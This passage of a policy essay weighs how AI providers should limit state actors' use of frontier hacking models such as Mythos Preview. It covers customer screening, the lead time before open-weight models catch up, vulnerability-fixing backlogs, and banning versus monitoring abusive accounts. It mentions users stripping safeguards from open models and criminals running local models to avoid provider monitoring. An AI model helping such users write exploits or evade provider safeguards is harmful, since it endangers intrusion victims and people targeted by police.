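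The hardest applicant to screen would be a real penetration-testing company that also works for an intelligence service, because it could show a registration number, satisfied clients and qualified staff. Anthropic could still monitor which systems the company attacks and ask for proof that the owners of those systems gave permission.

### How long defenders have

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. It calls the time before they catch up "preparation time" for defenders, but warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits.

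These figures suggest that if open-weight models can repeat the jump, they should match Mythos Preview roughly four to seven months after its April release, between August and November 2026. If they keep to the older trend, they should take about seven months longer, until March to June 2027. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

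Events so far fit the early part of that range better than seemed likely in the summer. In the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 produced no exploit that gave full control. Moonshot released the far stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, about six and a half months after Project Glasswing began, and made its weights public on 4 November. No published test shows that it matches Mythos Preview, so defenders may still have a lead, but probably not a long one.

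### How defenders used the time

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that defenders found through Project Glasswing between April and July, and 5,500 more from its own scans of open-source software by October. It rated more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger, because only some of its partners answered its survey.

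Fixing vulnerabilities has gone much more slowly than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its reports. By 2 November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added about 215 findings a day, while the ledger had gained one fix every four days.

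Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, calls this "a staggering failure". The ledger probably makes the programme look worse than it is. It seems to cover mainly open-source software, so it would leave out whatever Microsoft or a bank fixed in its own code. It is also incomplete, since Garrity traced 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. There is still a real backlog, and Anthropic wrote in May that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

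Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Curl's developers, whose software many other programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, and rated six as low severity.

Garrity also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, but this doesn't support Garrity's conclusion that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Attackers never use most published flaws, and they should use even fewer if defenders find and fix them first, so we would expect a low number whether the programme worked or was never needed.

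A security fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw. Check Point Research describes a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running AI models, that attackers were using within 12 hours of the public warning. A list of newly fixed flaws can therefore endanger a company that installs updates only once a month.

Anthropic has since put more effort into repairs. In August it set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can pay for a model to write a patch, but a volunteer still has to check it. Juby Babu of Reuters reports that the Pentagon is also using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government, even as it tries to stop using Anthropic's products.

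### Banning or watching

When a provider bans a state user, it also stops seeing what that user does. Losing that view matters because victims rarely notice that an attacker used AI. Check Point Research writes that all the operations in its spring review came to light through the attackers' mistakes or a provider's monitoring. People on criminal forums already advise each other to run open models themselves so that no company can monitor them.

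A provider could instead leave an account open and use what it sees to warn victims. Return to the team that manages 40 intrusions a month with the frontier model and 30 with the substitute. If warnings stop a share *s* of its intrusions, the team carries out 40 × (1 − s). A perfect ban would leave it with 30, so watching prevents more if

*s > (40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 25%*

If the substitute were poor and allowed only 15 intrusions, warnings would have to stop more than 62% of intrusions. If it allowed 38, they would need to stop only a little over 5%. The case for monitoring therefore gets stronger as open-weight models catch up.

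Whether a provider could stop a quarter of a team's intrusions depends on how fast the team works. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud system in about three hours. At that speed, a warning would often arrive too late. Spies who want to stay in a ministry's email for months give the provider much more time.

Monitoring can also reveal information unrelated to any one victim, such as the Iranian handbooks on American naval forces. After the operator of the virologists' platform returned, for example, Anthropic found documents suggesting that the virus research had gone beyond a grant proposal.

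There are strong objections to deliberately tolerating such an account, some of them legal. Sanctions are one problem, because a company that has identified its customer can no longer say it didn't know. If its model then helps with a break-in, the victim might sue, and a prosecutor might ask why the company let it happen. American privacy law also limits what some online services may voluntarily give the government, and how those limits apply to chatbots is unsettled.

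The ethical objection to keeping an account open to gather intelligence is that doing so can harm other people. The Chinese police academy user got a list of ten private citizens for the police to control. If Anthropic had kept that account open to learn more about Chinese policing, it would have knowingly helped to pick people for interrogation, and it would have struggled to warn them safely. A Moscow procurement manager's spreadsheets are different because they reveal suppliers without putting anyone in immediate danger.

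Police face the same problem when they let a crime continue in order to learn who is behind it. The FBI secretly ran Anom, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and the messages led to more than 800 arrests in 2021. But the FBI had legal authority and answered to supervisors and courts. A private company that did this alone would be deciding which victims to leave unprotected, and its honest customers would have good reason to wonder who was reading their conversations.

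Providers mostly delay only briefly before cutting off access. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. A short delay sacrifices some intelligence but limits the harm the company knowingly allows. Longer monitoring is easier to defend if a government agency with a court order requests it, the user's work threatens nobody directly, and the safeguards still block the worst requests.

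### Restrict, give up or buy time

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do with them.

The US Commerce Department's export control bureau, under Jeffrey Kessler, has restricted access the most. Its June order required a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos or Fable. Anthropic also favours tight limits, but bases them on customers' country and ownership. It bans Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate and argues that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

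The best argument for this position is that restrictions strengthen each other. A ban on Claude achieves little if Kimi is just as good, but limits on chips and copying may keep Kimi behind. The Decoder suggests that copying may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking in July. If Moonshot did copy from Claude, as the Trump administration says, Claude's safeguards may have prevented it from copying the hacking skills.

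That result didn't last. By October, Moonshot had a version of Kimi that scored 90.5% on a hacking test, and the company chose to weaken the public release. Tight restrictions also have serious drawbacks. The June order led Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, including American defenders.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments will struggle to keep powerful models away from bad actors, because the knowledge needed to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They would rather make society more resilient to the spread of such models.

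Their argument is strongest for open-weight models. A restriction has to work at every provider every day, and a developer can undercut it by publishing a model once. UK AISI doesn't share their conclusion, but it agrees that nobody can withdraw a published model or monitor all its copies, and that users can often remove its safeguards easily.

Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right, since Epoch AI also thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Mythos's advantage in exploiting them is harder to dispute. In a Firefox test that Check Point Research cites, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos produced 181.

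So this position is right about most office work, where a good substitute already exists, but it goes too far for difficult hacking, where a substitute close behind the frontier model is still less useful. In the starting example, the substitute was three quarters as good as the frontier model, and blocking half the team's use still prevented five intrusions a month. Benchmarks may also make substitutes look closer than they are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought Kimi K3 had exceptionally strong scores but was somewhat brittle (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

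The third view is that restrictions don't need to last, as long as defenders use the time to prepare. Anthropic presents Project Glasswing this way, and UK AISI argues that defenders have a short time before today's best hacking skills become available without safeguards.

This seems the most convincing case for restricting the strongest hacking models, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whichever model the attacker uses. Suppose 12 of the team's 40 monthly intrusions depend on flaws that nobody has fixed. If defenders fix half of those flaws during the head start, they prevent six intrusions a month, even after the open-weight model catches up. The real number would be lower because the team will look for other ways in.

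But the argument depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they find thousands and fix few before attackers have equally good models, the restriction will have delayed the attacks without preventing many. The public count of 217 fixes is not encouraging, even if it misses a lot of private work.

Delaying state actors also helps much less outside hacking. Dissidents have no equivalent of a software patch to stop a police bureau from summarising their public posts, and a few months' delay gives the people on its lists little they could use to protect themselves.
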